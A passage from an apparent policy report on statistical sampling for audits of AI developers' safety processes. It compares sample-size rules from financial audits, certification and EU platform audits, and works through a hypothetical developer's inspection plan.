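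AICPA gives the same two figures, but derives them from the defect rate the auditor expects. An auditor who expects no defects examines 59 items, and one who expects about 1 percent examines 93. The number rises steeply as the expected rate approaches the tolerable rate, to 181 at 2 percent and 361 at 3 percent. AICPA includes the largest samples in its guide only for illustration and doesn't suggest they would be worth the cost. That generally seems right, because telling 3 percent from 5 percent takes a lot of evidence and the difference may not affect what anyone does next.

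A sampling plan's operating characteristic curve plots the chance of passing against the true defect rate. A perfect plan would pass every process below the tolerable rate and fail every process above it, so its curve would drop straight down at that rate. Real curves fall more gradually, but larger samples make them steeper. The table gives points on the curves of three plans for a large population.

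| True defect rate | Chance of passing: 59 items, none defective | 93 items, at most 1 defective | 181 items, at most 4 defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | 92% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 55% | 76% | 96% |
| 2% | 30% | 44% | 70% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

### Passing a bad process and failing a good one

An acceptance plan can pass a bad process or fail a good one. In manufacturing, the chance of passing a bad batch is called the consumer's risk, and the chance of failing a good one is called the producer's risk. All three plans in the table have nearly the same consumer's risk at a defect rate of 5 percent, but their producer's risks at a rate of 1 percent are 45, 24 and 4 percent. To keep both risks below 5 percent at these two rates, the auditor needs a single sample of at least 181 items. A developer with a good process therefore has some reason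 to want a larger sample, if the plan allows a few defects.

A badly worded rule can leave one of these errors uncontrolled. EU law on measuring instruments, such as scales and meters, sets sampling conditions in terms of a 95 percent and a 5 percent probability of accepting a batch. According to Müller, the authorities read the first condition as requiring a producer's risk of *more* than 5 percent, which sets no upper limit. The smallest sample that complies is 42 instruments with none defective, and this plan rejects a batch with 1 percent defective about 34 percent of the time. A plan with 88 instruments and two defects allowed rejects the same batch about 6 percent of the time. Müller thinks capping both risks would be more reasonable. California could avoid the problem when it writes its criteria for verification organizations by specifying a good rate, a bad rate and the highest acceptable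 chance of error at each, instead of only a sample size.

The auditor must also decide what to conclude if the evidence is weak. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an AI audit as a hypothesis test and compares the starting hypothesis to a legal presumption, where whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof. Under the plans above, the auditor presumes that the process is bad until the sample shows otherwise. If Corvane's auditor examines only 20 changes and finds no defects, she can't pass the process, because a process with a 5 percent defect rate would produce that result 36 percent of the time.

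Now suppose the auditor presumes the process is good, and fails it only if a process with a 5 percent defect rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of producing at least as many defects as she found. She would need to find at least four defects among the 20 items to fail it. Three defects, or 15 percent of the sample, would not be enough. Under this presumption a small sample favours the developer, who would have reason to ask for one. It seems much better to pass the process only if the sample provides good evidence that its defect rate is acceptable, particularly when the developer is paying the auditor and influences how long she works.

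### Stopping early

An auditor who plans to examine 93 items and allow one defect can stop if she finds two among the first 30. The process has already failed, and the other 63 items can't change that. The AICPA says an auditor need not continue if the result would be unacceptable even with no defects in the rest of the sample.

Extending a sample because the result was disappointing makes an auditor more likely to pass a bad process. Suppose she plans to examine 59 items and allow no defects, but finds one. Corvane's managers call it a fluke and suggest examining 34 more, for a total of 93 items with one defect allowed. If she finds another defect, they suggest going on to 124 items with two allowed, then 153 with three, then 181 with four. Any one of these plans, chosen in advance, would give a process with a 5 percent defect rate at most a 5 percent chance of passing. But if she tries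 them in turn and stops at the first pass, her probability of passing such a process rises from 4.8 percent after the first attempt to 7.5 percent after the second and 11.7 percent after the fifth.

An auditor who accepts any sample that passes but tests more items whenever one fails is more likely to pass a control that should fail. In the extreme case, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, an analyst who keeps checking an ordinary test indefinitely as data come in is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. For samples without a statistical design, AICPA's guide said that an auditor with an unsatisfactory result might test additional items, although AICPA considered it more efficient to rely less on the control.

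An auditor can sample in stages if she fixes the stages beforehand and makes each one strict enough to allow for the others. AICPA gives a four-stage example with a tolerable defect rate of 5 percent and a 10 percent risk of passing a bad process. The auditor passes the process if she finds no defects in the first 50 items, at most one in 101, at most two in 152 or at most three in 203. She fails it as soon as she finds four. Single samples that allow the same numbers of defects at the same risk would need only 45, 77, 105 and 132 items. The staged samples are larger because the auditor has several chances to pass the process. Sampling in stages can still save work. If the true defect rate is 0.5 percent, AICPA puts the average at 65 items, compared with 77 for a single sample that allows one defect.

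The auditor can also decide after every item whether to pass the process, fail it or continue, using limits she calculated in advance. Klie and colleagues tried this on two collections of labelled text with known errors, treating an error rate of 1 percent as acceptable and 3 percent as unacceptable. In the first collection, 6.4 percent of the sentences had errors. A single-sample plan needed 585 items to reject it, while inspecting one item at a time needed 92 on average. The second collection had an error rate of 2 percent, between the acceptable and unacceptable rates, and inspecting one item at a time made less difference, reducing the number of items from 682 to 462. The method therefore saves the most inspection when the process is clearly good or clearly bad, but the auditor doesn't know at the start whether it is.

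### Tests that allow the auditor to stop at any time

Plans with fixed stages are awkward when an audit is delayed, or when the auditor learns something halfway through that makes her want to continue. Anytime-valid tests keep their stated error rate no matter when or why she stops. They are easiest to understand as a series of bets.

The auditor starts with one imaginary dollar and bets against the claim that at least 5 percent of items are defective. Each time she finds a good item, she multiplies her money by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042. Each time she finds a defect, she multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The 0.99 and 0.01 are the chances of a good and a defective item if the defect rate is 1 percent, which is roughly the rate she hopes to show. If the true rate is exactly 5 percent, the bet is fair, because 0.95 × 0.99/0.95 + 0.05 × 0.01/0.05 equals 1. At higher rates she loses money on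 average.

Someone who starts with one dollar and plays a fair or losing game, without going into debt, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 dollars, a result known as Ville's inequality. Because this limit covers the whole game, the auditor can check her total after every item and pass the process if it reaches 20 dollars, with at most a 5 percent risk of passing a bad process.

This freedom requires inspecting some extra items. With these bets she reaches 20 dollars after 73 items if none is defective, 113 if one is and 153 if two are. A single sample would need 59, 93 and 124 items in the same cases. She could reduce the 73 to 59 by betting everything on finding no defects, which multiplies her money by 1/0.95 with each non-defective item. This is equivalent to the zero-defect rule, because one defect would leave her with nothing.

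Showing that a process is bad can take far fewer items. Suppose the auditor also bets against the claim that *at most* 5 percent of items are defective, and chooses bets that pay well if the true rate is 25 percent. A defect now multiplies her money by 5 and a good item by about 0.79. Three defects among the first ten items would take her past 20 dollars, and she could fail the process without examining any more. Zhou and colleagues similarly run two tests side by side, one to find a failure in an AI system and one to certify that an audit has passed, and sometimes reach a conclusion after as few as 20 observations.

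Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, extend the betting approach to financial records. They bet against every possible error rate at once and discard a rate when the bet against it has won enough. The remaining rates form a range that narrows as the audit goes on and, at a stated confidence, contains the true rate throughout. Statisticians call this series of ranges a confidence sequence. Because auditors don't examine the same record twice, the method also recalculates what each rate implies about the remaining records, which would matter for Corvane's 1,200 changes.

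Election auditors can use confidence sequences in the same way. *RiLACS* (2021) describes a method in which they draw ballots until the whole range for the announced winner's vote share is above 50 percent, then certify the result. They can keep drawing ballots for more assurance without increasing the risk of error. Corvane's auditor could pass the recipe changes once the whole range was below 5 percent.

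An auditor still can't choose suspicious items and generalize from them to the whole population. In the method of Zhou and colleagues, she can target any subgroup she suspects, but she samples at random within it, and the test shows whether a weak subgroup exists. They warn that results from arbitrary sampling can't establish a system's average performance. If she searches only where she suspects problems and finds none, she has learned something, but she can't calculate the overall defect rate from that result.

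### What the calculations assume

These sample sizes assume that the auditor selects items at random. For a simple random sample, every item on the list must have the same chance of selection, and nobody should be able to alter an item after learning that it will be examined. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a method for checking a company that trains a model on someone else's behalf, has the company seal a record of each training step before anyone draws the random numbers that determine which steps to check.

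The auditor also has to examine every item she draws. If Corvane's managers can ask her to replace an item because the team is busy before a launch, the sample will tend to leave out rushed work, where defects are probably more common. Bodkin and colleagues sensibly let auditors decide during preparation that a contribution doesn't need a full audit, unless they selected it at random to support a statistical guarantee.

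Bodkin et al. and Klie et al. both assume that defects occur independently. An auditor needs this assumption when she makes predictions about future work or observes repeated runs of an agent. But if she draws individual items at random from a fixed list, the detection probability is the same even if all the defects have a common cause, because the randomness comes from the draw. Suppose 60 of Corvane's 1,200 changes are unreviewed, and all 60 come from the same training run. A random sample of 57 changes still has a 95 percent chance of including at least one unreviewed change.

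Drawing items in groups can lower the auditor's chance of finding the problem. If she picks one of the eight runs at random, perhaps because it is easier to get all her records from one team, and examines 57 changes from that run, her chance can't exceed 12.5 percent, because she made only one random choice among the eight runs.

Finally, the calculations assume that the auditor recognizes every defect she examines. *ReplayAudit* calculates the chance of drawing a tampered training step separately from the chance of drawing a step that the auditor's check would reject. The two differ if the check misses some tampering. If 5 percent of Corvane's transcripts are defective, a sample of 59 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one defective transcript. If the inspector recognizes only half of the defects she examines, the chance that she reports at least one falls to about 78 percent.

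## Sample sizes in established audits, and how well they have worked

Financial auditors and certification bodies have sampled company records for decades, but they seldom set sample sizes from a detection probability, as Corvane's auditor did. Many use rules of thumb, and their samples can look too small. The sizes are easier to understand given the other evidence these auditors collect, which an auditor of an AI developer may not have.

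### Financial audits

To test a control, a financial auditor takes a sample of the occasions when staff should have carried out a required step, such as approving a payment, and checks whether they did. This closely resembles process auditing. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies and inspects the firms that perform them. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, has rules that date back to 1983.

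The standard does not require a particular sample size. The auditor first chooses a tolerable rate, which is the highest rate of failures in a control that she would accept while still relying on it. PCAOB considers 5 percent or less reasonable if she plans to rely heavily on the control and has no other test of it. It considers 10 percent or more reasonable if she will rely on the control less or can also interview staff and watch them work. She then decides how much risk of wrongly trusting the control she will accept, and PCAOB mentions 5 to 10 percent.

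In PCAOB's worked example, an auditor with a tolerable deviation rate of 5 percent examines 60 items. She may accept the control if she finds no deviations, and may conclude that the risk is too high if she finds two or more. This agrees with the zero-defect rule, since a process with a 5 percent deviation rate would produce 60 items without a deviation only 4.6 percent of the time. The example doesn't cover exactly one deviation, but she shouldn't accept the control then either, since the same process would produce at most one deviation in 60 items about 19 percent of the time.

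Auditors may set sample sizes by judgment instead of statistics, but the PCAOB expects the resulting sample to be about as large as an efficient statistical one, or larger. ISA 530, the international standard on audit sampling, also lets auditors choose the sample size. Many base it on how often the control operates, commonly testing 25 items for a control that operates daily or more often.

If all 25 sampled items are good, the auditor can say with 90 percent confidence that the defect rate is below about 9 percent. A sample of 25 is adequate for a tolerable rate of 10 percent, because a process with that defect rate would pass only 7 percent of the time. It is much too small for a tolerable rate of 5 percent, because a process with that defect rate would pass 28 percent of the time.

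Financial auditors can accept these rates partly because a missed step often does no harm. The PCAOB notes that a payment without a recorded approval may still be proper, so there are usually fewer errors in the accounts than deviations from the controls. An AI auditor could apply the same reasoning to minor defects, but not to critical ones.

Financial auditors also have a second line of evidence. Besides testing controls, they test the amounts in the accounts directly, for example by asking customers to confirm what they owe. PCAOB describes how the two combine with a simple model:

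AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the risk that a serious error remains undetected after the audit. IR is the risk that such an error would arise if the company had no controls, and CR is the risk that the controls would fail to stop it. AP is the risk that the auditor's checks other than sampling, such as comparing this year's figures with last year's, would miss it. TD is the risk that her sample of individual transactions would miss it too.

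Suppose an auditor wants audit risk (AR) to be 5 percent. She sets inherent risk (IR) at the maximum of 100 percent, control risk (CR) at 50 percent, and the risk that analytical procedures miss the error (AP) at 30 percent. The allowable risk that the test of details misses it (TD) is then 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33 percent. She can accept a one-in-three chance that this last sample misses the error because the error would also have to get past the controls and the analytical procedures. The PCAOB offers the model as an aid to judgment, not as an exact formula, and the multiplication is accurate only to the extent that the checks fail independently.

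Corvane's auditor has less other evidence to combine with her sample. A financial auditor can write to a bank to confirm a balance, but she has no equivalent way to confirm that a safety review took place. Tests of the finished model wouldn't show whether anyone reviewed the changes to it. If the sample is her only evidence, CR and AP are both 100 percent, and the sample alone has to reduce the risk to 5 percent.

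Two other PCAOB rules suit AI audits without changes. If an auditor can't examine a sampled item, she should ordinarily count it as a deviation. She also can't find omitted items by sampling recorded ones, so to look for unrecorded sales, she might start from shipping documents instead of the sales ledger.

### Certification and the square-root rule

Certification bodies check whether a company's management system meets a published standard. A management system is the company's set of policies, responsibilities and routines for an area such as quality or information security. ISO/IEC 17021-1 is the general standard for certification bodies, and ISO/IEC 42006 applies to those that certify AI management systems.

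A company with hundreds of branches can't expect the certifier to visit them all. The International Accreditation Forum sets a minimum number of visits in a mandatory document on applying ISO/IEC 17021-1 (IAF, 2023). For a first audit, the certifier must visit at least the square root of the number of sites, rounded up. The yearly surveillance audits that follow require only 0.6 times the square root. Recertification requires the full square root again, or 0.8 times it if the management system has worked well.

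These figures come from the June 2023 edition, and IAF lists a later one from that October. A new body replaced IAF on January 1, 2026, according to Global ACI's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026). But existing requirements remain in effect during the transition, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, guidance from the US accreditation body ANAB.

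The square-root rule works poorly for finding isolated defects. If a company has 25 sites, the certifier visits 5. If 2 of the 25 are defective, the chance that 5 random visits miss both is 20/25 × 19/24, or 63 percent, so the audit has only a 37 percent chance of finding at least one. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take 19 visits. The table covers companies of different sizes, each with 8 percent of its sites defective.

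| Sites | Visits at first audit | Defective sites | Chance that random visits find at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 2 | 37% |
| 100 | 10 | 8 | 58% |
| 400 | 20 | 32 | 82% |
| 1,700 | 42 | 136 | 97% |

A smaller company is much more likely to escape detection than a larger one with the same defect rate, because the rule does not account for how large a share of a short list an auditor has to examine.

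The real chances may be lower or higher than these, because only a quarter of the visits have to be random. With 5 visits, that means 2 random ones, which would find one of the two defective sites 16 percent of the time. The certifier picks the rest by looking at complaints, earlier audit results and recent changes, and tries to make the sites as different from each other as possible. Those visits may well find more than random ones would, but the detection formula doesn't cover them.

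If the first audit and the next two surveillance audits all go to different sites, the certifier visits 5 + 3 + 3 = 11 of the 25, which raises the chance of reaching a defective one to 70 percent. This assumes that the certifier chooses randomly among the unvisited sites and that the same two sites stay defective throughout.

IAF designed the rule to give "adequate confidence" that the system works at every site, at a cost that makes the audit practical, rather than to reach a stated probability. The confidence comes largely from central controls. All the sites must share one management system under a central office, which the certifier audits at least once a year, and the company must run internal audits of every site. The certifier will find a bad central procedure on almost any visit, but may easily miss two local managers who ignore a good one.

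Under IAF rules, when the certifier finds a fault at one site, the company has to investigate whether it affects the others. A major fault at any site blocks certification for all of them until the company corrects it, and the company can't avoid this by dropping that site from the audit. This last rule would be worth copying in AI audits, because a developer could easily ask to leave out a problematic team.

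The square-root rule fits AI developers badly. IAF allows sampling only among sites that do very similar work, such as bank branches or franchise stores. If the sites do different work, the certifier must visit all of them at the first audit and at recertification, and 30 percent of them in surveillance years. An AI developer may also have only one site under IAF's definitions. IAF's own example of a "virtual site" is a design and development organization whose employees all work remotely in a cloud environment, and a virtual site counts as one site when the certifier calculates audit time. If Corvane had 25 research teams working this way, the square-root rule might require the certifier to look at only one. Standards for particular fields take precedence over IAF's document, so a rule for AI certification could fix this.

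The rule also covers only the number of sites, not the number of records to read at each. As an illustration, an auditor who applied it to records at Corvane would examine 3 of 8 large training runs, 7 of 40 approvals, 35 of 1,200 recipe changes and 448 of 200,000 transcripts. She would spend most of her time on transcripts and never look at five of the eight runs.

### The EU's audits of online platforms

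The closest legal model for technology companies is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It requires very large platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. As with most AI audits, the company selects the auditor and signs the contract. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules.

Under Article 12, the auditor chooses the sample size and method "without interference by the audited provider". The sample must be representative of the audited period and, where appropriate, account for algorithms that treat users differently, groups such as minors, and changes to the service. The auditor must aim to minimize the risk of missing something relevant, and must justify the sample size and method in the audit report.

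There is no minimum sample size. The European Commission explains in the preamble that sampling is meant to keep audits efficient and proportionate, and it describes the goal as reducing the risk that the sample leads to a different conclusion than a full examination would. Taken literally, an instruction to minimize that risk would mean examining everything. For personalized services, the auditor should sample from the different groups of users, or work out the margin of error and explain why it is acceptable.

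Another provision may do more to prevent samples that are too small. For each obligation, the auditor has to report a materiality threshold, the point beyond which failings would reasonably affect the conclusion. This is essentially a tolerable rate. If an auditor reports a threshold of 5 percent and a sample of 25 items with no failings, any reader can work out that the sample is too small. But the auditor is also allowed to express the threshold in words, and readers can't check a sample size against a phrase like "no significant failings".

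The auditor must design the methods before starting, and the report must describe any later changes. This makes it harder to keep enlarging a sample without disclosure until the platform passes. The auditor must always test the platform's internal controls, but has to test compliance itself only where there are reasonable doubts or the auditor thinks it necessary. A negative conclusion on any one legal obligation makes the overall opinion on those obligations negative.

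The platform still has some influence over the standard it must meet. The European Commission expects auditors to base their criteria on the benchmarks the platform uses to monitor itself. An auditor who finds those benchmarks weak can criticize them, but if the platform meets them, the conclusion is "positive with comments". The same problem arises when AI developers write their own safety frameworks.

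Platforms must publish the audit report three months after the audit ends, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's law portal. Outsiders should therefore be able to read the auditor's reasons for the sample size, which the White House accord does not guarantee. Requiring reasons makes the choice of sample easier to challenge, though it can't stop an auditor from using a poor one. California could adopt Article 12 almost unchanged for its verification organizations and add a requirement to state the threshold as a number wherever the auditor is counting items.

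### How often auditors fall short

The PCAOB's inspections give the best available numbers on how well audits work. Inspectors review a selection of completed audits and look for cases where the audit firm issued its opinion without enough suitable evidence. The most serious findings appear in Part I.A of each public report. A Part I.A finding means that the auditor didn't have good enough grounds for approving the company's accounts, though the accounts may still have been correct.

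The table gives the share of inspected audits with such findings at the Big Four, the firms that dominate audits of large companies. The figures for 2020 and 2021 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, and the rest from the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026).

| Inspection year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
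|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four audits with serious deficiencies | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

Other firms do worse. Across all inspected firms, the rate was 46 percent in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports that the next two firms by size, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34 and 33 percent in the reports for 2025, published in August 2026. The PCAOB also reviewed 103 audits of brokerage firms in 2025, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026). Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that the PCAOB found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage audits it selected, down from more than 75 percent the year before.

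The PCAOB doesn't choose all of the audits it inspects at random, so these figures don't estimate the failure rate for all audits. If it tends to pick difficult audits, the failure rate among the rest could be considerably lower. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) correctly cautions that the findings are not meant as a comprehensive assessment of a firm, although the Center represents the audit industry and has an interest in that reading.

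The rates also don't measure how often small samples were to blame, because an auditor can examine plenty of items and still fail by choosing the wrong test or accepting a bad explanation. At least some of the failures in the brokerage audits came from examining too little. King & Spalding lists revenue, journal entries and the evaluation of audit results as the areas with the most deficiencies, and the revenue problems generally involved too little testing.

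The fall in the Big Four's combined rate from 20 to 8 percent in 2025 is hard to interpret. Continuing the earlier trend would have given 14 to 17 percent. CLS Blue Sky Blog, a Columbia Law School publication, puts the probability that random variation explains the combined fall at about 1 in 14,000. Inspectors looked at 64 audits at each firm. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37 percent in 2023 to 28 percent in 2024 and 5 percent in 2025.

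Ruling out chance still leaves several explanations. The firms may have improved, and the Center for Audit Quality says they are making meaningful progress. The PCAOB may have selected easier audits. Or it may have become more lenient, as a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required staff reductions. Audit firms can also contest draft findings before publication. The four reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas all four had the same date a year earlier. The post cites this as a possible sign of intervention, but describes the idea as speculation about a confidential process.

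Inspectors were still finding deficiencies at high rates at BDO and Grant Thornton. But that is weak evidence against the blog's suspicion, which concerns favours to the largest and most influential firms. The public evidence is not enough to tell how much of the fall reflects better auditing.

Even if the 8 percent figure is right, about one in twelve of the inspected audits lacked adequate support for its opinion. The biggest firms in an old profession did these audits under detailed standards, and an inspector checked their work every year. AI auditors have none of these advantages yet, so they may not do better.

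### What AI auditors can take from these fields

Sampling works best where staff repeat the same step many times, as they do for some of Corvane's controls. Reviews of recipe changes are much alike, so PCAOB's example of 60 items and a 5 percent tolerable rate applies directly. Large training runs are few and differ from each other, so IAF's requirement to visit every site that does different work is a better precedent for them.

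Established auditors can also assume that a control is roughly the same in December as it was in January. AI developers change faster. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases occur about every 110 days, and Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. Suppose Corvane revised its review procedure at every major release. A sample of 60 changes spread evenly over a year would contain only about 18 from each version of the procedure. If the latest version had a defect rate of 5 percent, those 18 changes would have a 60 percent chance of including a defect, compared with 95 percent if all 60 came from that version. The auditor would need a new sample for each version, or at least for each revision that affected the step she was testing.

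Auditors of AI developers also have fewer independent records to check. Companies must keep accounts by law, and their banks, suppliers and customers hold records of the same transactions. Most of an AI developer's evidence comes from its own systems, and often no outsider has a copy. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to preserve the supporting documents for their risk assessments for at least three years, and the European Commission has auditors check whether they did. Legislators could give AI auditors something to sample by creating a similar duty for approvals, test results and training logs, although this wouldn't ensure that the records were accurate.

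Standards for AI audits are also much less settled. Brundage and colleagues call them nascent and note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. They propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, a non-profit body with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

The PCAOB's record supports the idea, since without its inspections nobody would know that so many audits lacked evidence. It also suggests that the new body should draw some of its inspections at random and publish those results separately, so that nobody mistakes a change in how it picks the other cases for a change in audit quality. The body should also publish how many draft findings it dropped after auditors objected. With both figures, outsiders would have a much better chance of telling whether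 a fall like the one in 2025 came from a change in the auditors' work or in the inspector's.

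## Choosing which parts of the process to inspect, and how often

An auditor usually has several lists to sample from and too little time to examine everything on them. Suppose Corvane's auditor has 60 working days to inspect one quarter. She needs two days to review a large training run and a quarter of a day for a stage-gate approval, and she can review 10 recipe changes or 20 agent transcripts a day. Examining everything would take 10,146 days, including 10,000 for the transcripts.

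### Dividing 60 days of inspection

She first examines all 8 training runs and all 40 approvals, because a failure in any of them would be severe. This takes 26 days. A random sample would probably miss a single unreviewed recipe change that removed a safety filter, so she also searches the text of the changes for the names of safety filters and hazardous datasets. The search flags 60 of the 1,200 changes, and she examines all 60 in 6 days.

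Next she divides up the 1,140 unflagged changes. Benbouzid and colleagues break risks down by the development step where they arise, such as data management or deployment, so that the auditor can concentrate on the steps that raise major concerns. At Corvane, it is convenient to divide the changes by team because each team has its own managers and habits. The pre-training team (which runs the first and largest stage of training) made 660 of the changes, the post-training team (which then shapes how the model behaves) made 360, and the data team made 120.

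The auditor draws 30 changes at random from each team. If she instead drew 90 at random from the whole list, only nine or ten would come from the data team. If 12 of that team's changes were defective, the 90 would include at least one of them 63 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the 30 drawn from the team itself.

The drawback is that her check on the list as a whole is slightly weaker. If 5 percent of the 1,140 changes were defective, a sample of 90 from the whole list would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one defective change. With 30 from each team, that chance could fall to 94 percent in the worst case, where all the defects came from the pre-training team. This seems worth accepting, since a small team with bad habits could otherwise go unnoticed for a long time.

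She divides the transcripts by risk. About 10,000 come from agents that can alter training code or security settings, and she draws 100 of those and 60 of the other 190,000. This takes 8 days and leaves 11 in reserve for anything suspicious. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust their scope during the audit, because important issues may only become apparent then. An auditor who has committed every day in advance has no time left to follow up on them.

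The table shows the whole plan, with illustrative figures. The last column gives what she could conclude if she found no defects. For the random samples, these conclusions are at 95 percent confidence.

| Part of the process | Items | Examined | Days | Conclusion if she finds no defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 8 | 8 | 16 | No recognisable defects in any of them |
| Stage-gate approvals | 40 | 40 | 10 | No recognisable defects in any of them |
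| Flagged recipe changes | 60 | 60 | 6 | No recognisable defects in any of them |
| Other changes, pre-training | 660 | 30 | 3 | Under 10% defective |
| Other changes, post-training | 360 | 30 | 3 | Under 10% defective |
| Other changes, data | 120 | 30 | 3 | Under 10% defective |
| Transcripts, powerful agents | 10,000 | 100 | 5 | Under 3% defective |
| Other transcripts | 190,000 | 60 | 3 | Under 5% defective |
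| Reserve | – | – | 11 | – |

With this plan, she accepts that she will probably miss isolated defects among the unflagged changes. One unreviewed change by the pre-training team has a 4.5 percent chance of being in the sample. She will probably also miss rare failures in the ordinary transcripts. If staff ignored alerts in 190 of the 190,000, her sample of 60 would have only about a 6 percent chance of including at least one of them. She can't rank the teams either, because one defect in 30 for one team and none for another could easily be luck.

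She also has to be careful about clearing individual teams. If 10 percent of every team's changes were defective, there would be about a 10 percent chance that at least one team's sample contained no defects. Drawing 39 changes from each team would reduce that chance to below 5 percent but take nearly three more days.

Some kinds of inspection take much more of the auditors' time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 comprehension audits would occupy two auditors full time for about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours in total. That is about 45 hours per audit, so the 11 days in reserve would cover two. The developer's staff would spend only about 150 hours on the pilot, not counting time spent briefing the auditors and setting up their access.

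### Random selection and auditor judgement

Random selection lets the auditor draw conclusions about items she didn't examine. Staff also can't easily predict which items she will inspect, so they risk being caught whenever they skip a review. If a manager complains that she singled out his project, she can truthfully say that it was chosen at random.

An auditor who uses judgement to choose what to inspect finds rare defects sooner than one who samples at random, if her suspicions are good. Suppose 12 of Corvane's 1,200 changes skipped review, and 6 of those were among 60 changes that engineers made in the last two days before a training run. If the auditor draws 20 of those 60 at random, she has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one that skipped review, compared with 18 percent if she draws 20 from the whole list.

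But one in ten rushed changes is defective, compared with one in a hundred on the whole list, so reporting the rate among rushed changes as Corvane's overall rate would exaggerate the problem tenfold. If rushed changes were no more likely to be defective than the rest, the auditor would have gained nothing by concentrating on them.

Bodkin and colleagues combine targeted and random selection. Auditors may conduct only a set number of audits in a period and take only a limited amount of any one unit's time. Within these limits, they have considerable discretion and can choose a contribution at random, because it is important or new, because they haven't looked at that part of the organization, or because metrics suggest that people gave it little attention. Some audits should be random, either across the whole organization or within each unit, so that the results can show trends.

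The proposed metrics come largely from logs of staff working with AI agents. They include how specific people's instructions were, how often they questioned or corrected an agent, and how long they spent inspecting its output. Most of the metrics are untested, and Bodkin and colleagues caution that understanding can be poor even when the metrics are stable, and that the metrics can change for other reasons. They suggest checking whether the metrics predict audit results. This requires random audits, because auditors who only look where the metrics are bad will miss failures where the metrics are good.

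After choosing a contribution, the auditors study its code, experiments and decision records without telling the contributors. If the evidence suggests that the contributors understood the work, or that the risk is low, the auditors can skip meeting them and instead give their evidence and reasons in a *screening report*. In this report, the auditors don't judge the contribution and can't require the team to fix anything. A contribution can fail only if the contributors don't show in a meeting that they understand it.

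Auditors can't use a screening report to skip a contribution they drew at random. Suppose they draw 20 contributions, 3 of which would fail. If they skip 5 with excellent documentation, all of which would have passed, the failure rate rises from 15 to 20 percent. If they skip 5 because the teams are busy, and 2 of those would have failed, the rate falls to 7 percent. A reader who sees only the final rate can't tell which happened.

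Bodkin and colleagues also want reports to separate audits chosen for coverage from those chosen because of risk factors. A review board should watch for gaps in coverage and for trends in the number of screening reports. That would reveal auditors who screened out almost everything, but not how often they were wrong to, because screened-out contributions never reach the meeting where they could fail. The board could find out by fully auditing a few of these contributions, chosen at random.

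### Checking what a filter passed over

Corvane's auditor has the same problem with her keyword search. She examined all 60 flagged changes, but an engineer may have altered a safety filter in a change that didn't mention the filter by name. She can't learn from the flagged changes how many such changes the search missed.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for any search that decides which items people will review, such as the first search for relevant documents in a lawsuit. Applied to Corvane, the proof compares a case where none of the 1,140 unflagged changes touches a safety filter with one where all of them do. The 60 flagged changes are identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only those can't tell the cases apart. Without further assumptions about how the search works, she can conclude only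 that it missed at most 1,140 changes.

She therefore has to sample from the unflagged changes. If she draws *n* of them at random and none touches a safety filter, the share of the whole list that the search missed is, with confidence 1 − δ, at most

p₀ × (1 − δ^(1/n))

Here p₀ is the share of the list that the search passed over, and δ is the risk of error she accepts. At Corvane p₀ is 0.95. With 90 changes and a 5 percent risk of error, the limit is 3.1 percent of the list, or about 37 changes. (She would have to draw the 90 from all the unflagged changes together, because the formula doesn't hold for 30 from each team.)

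A search that misses at most 3.1 percent may still miss a large share of the relevant changes. If 50 of the 60 flagged changes did touch safety filters and the search missed another 37, it found only 50 of 87, or 57 percent. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari similarly warn that if 1 percent of items are relevant, showing that a search missed no more than 0.5 percent of all items guarantees only that it found at least half of the relevant ones.

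To show that the search missed at most 5 changes, and so found at least 50 out of 55, the auditor needs a much larger sample. The exact formula for short lists gives 448 changes, and none of them can turn out to affect a safety filter. She has time for this because she only has to check what each change affects, not whether anyone reviewed it. At 100 changes a day, the work takes about four and a half days, which leaves six and a half in reserve.

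If the auditor finds a change that the search missed, she can add keywords, but she then needs a fresh sample to test the new version. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require her to finalize the search before she looks at the results that will certify it, because a search adjusted to catch the misses in one sample will look better on that sample than it really is.

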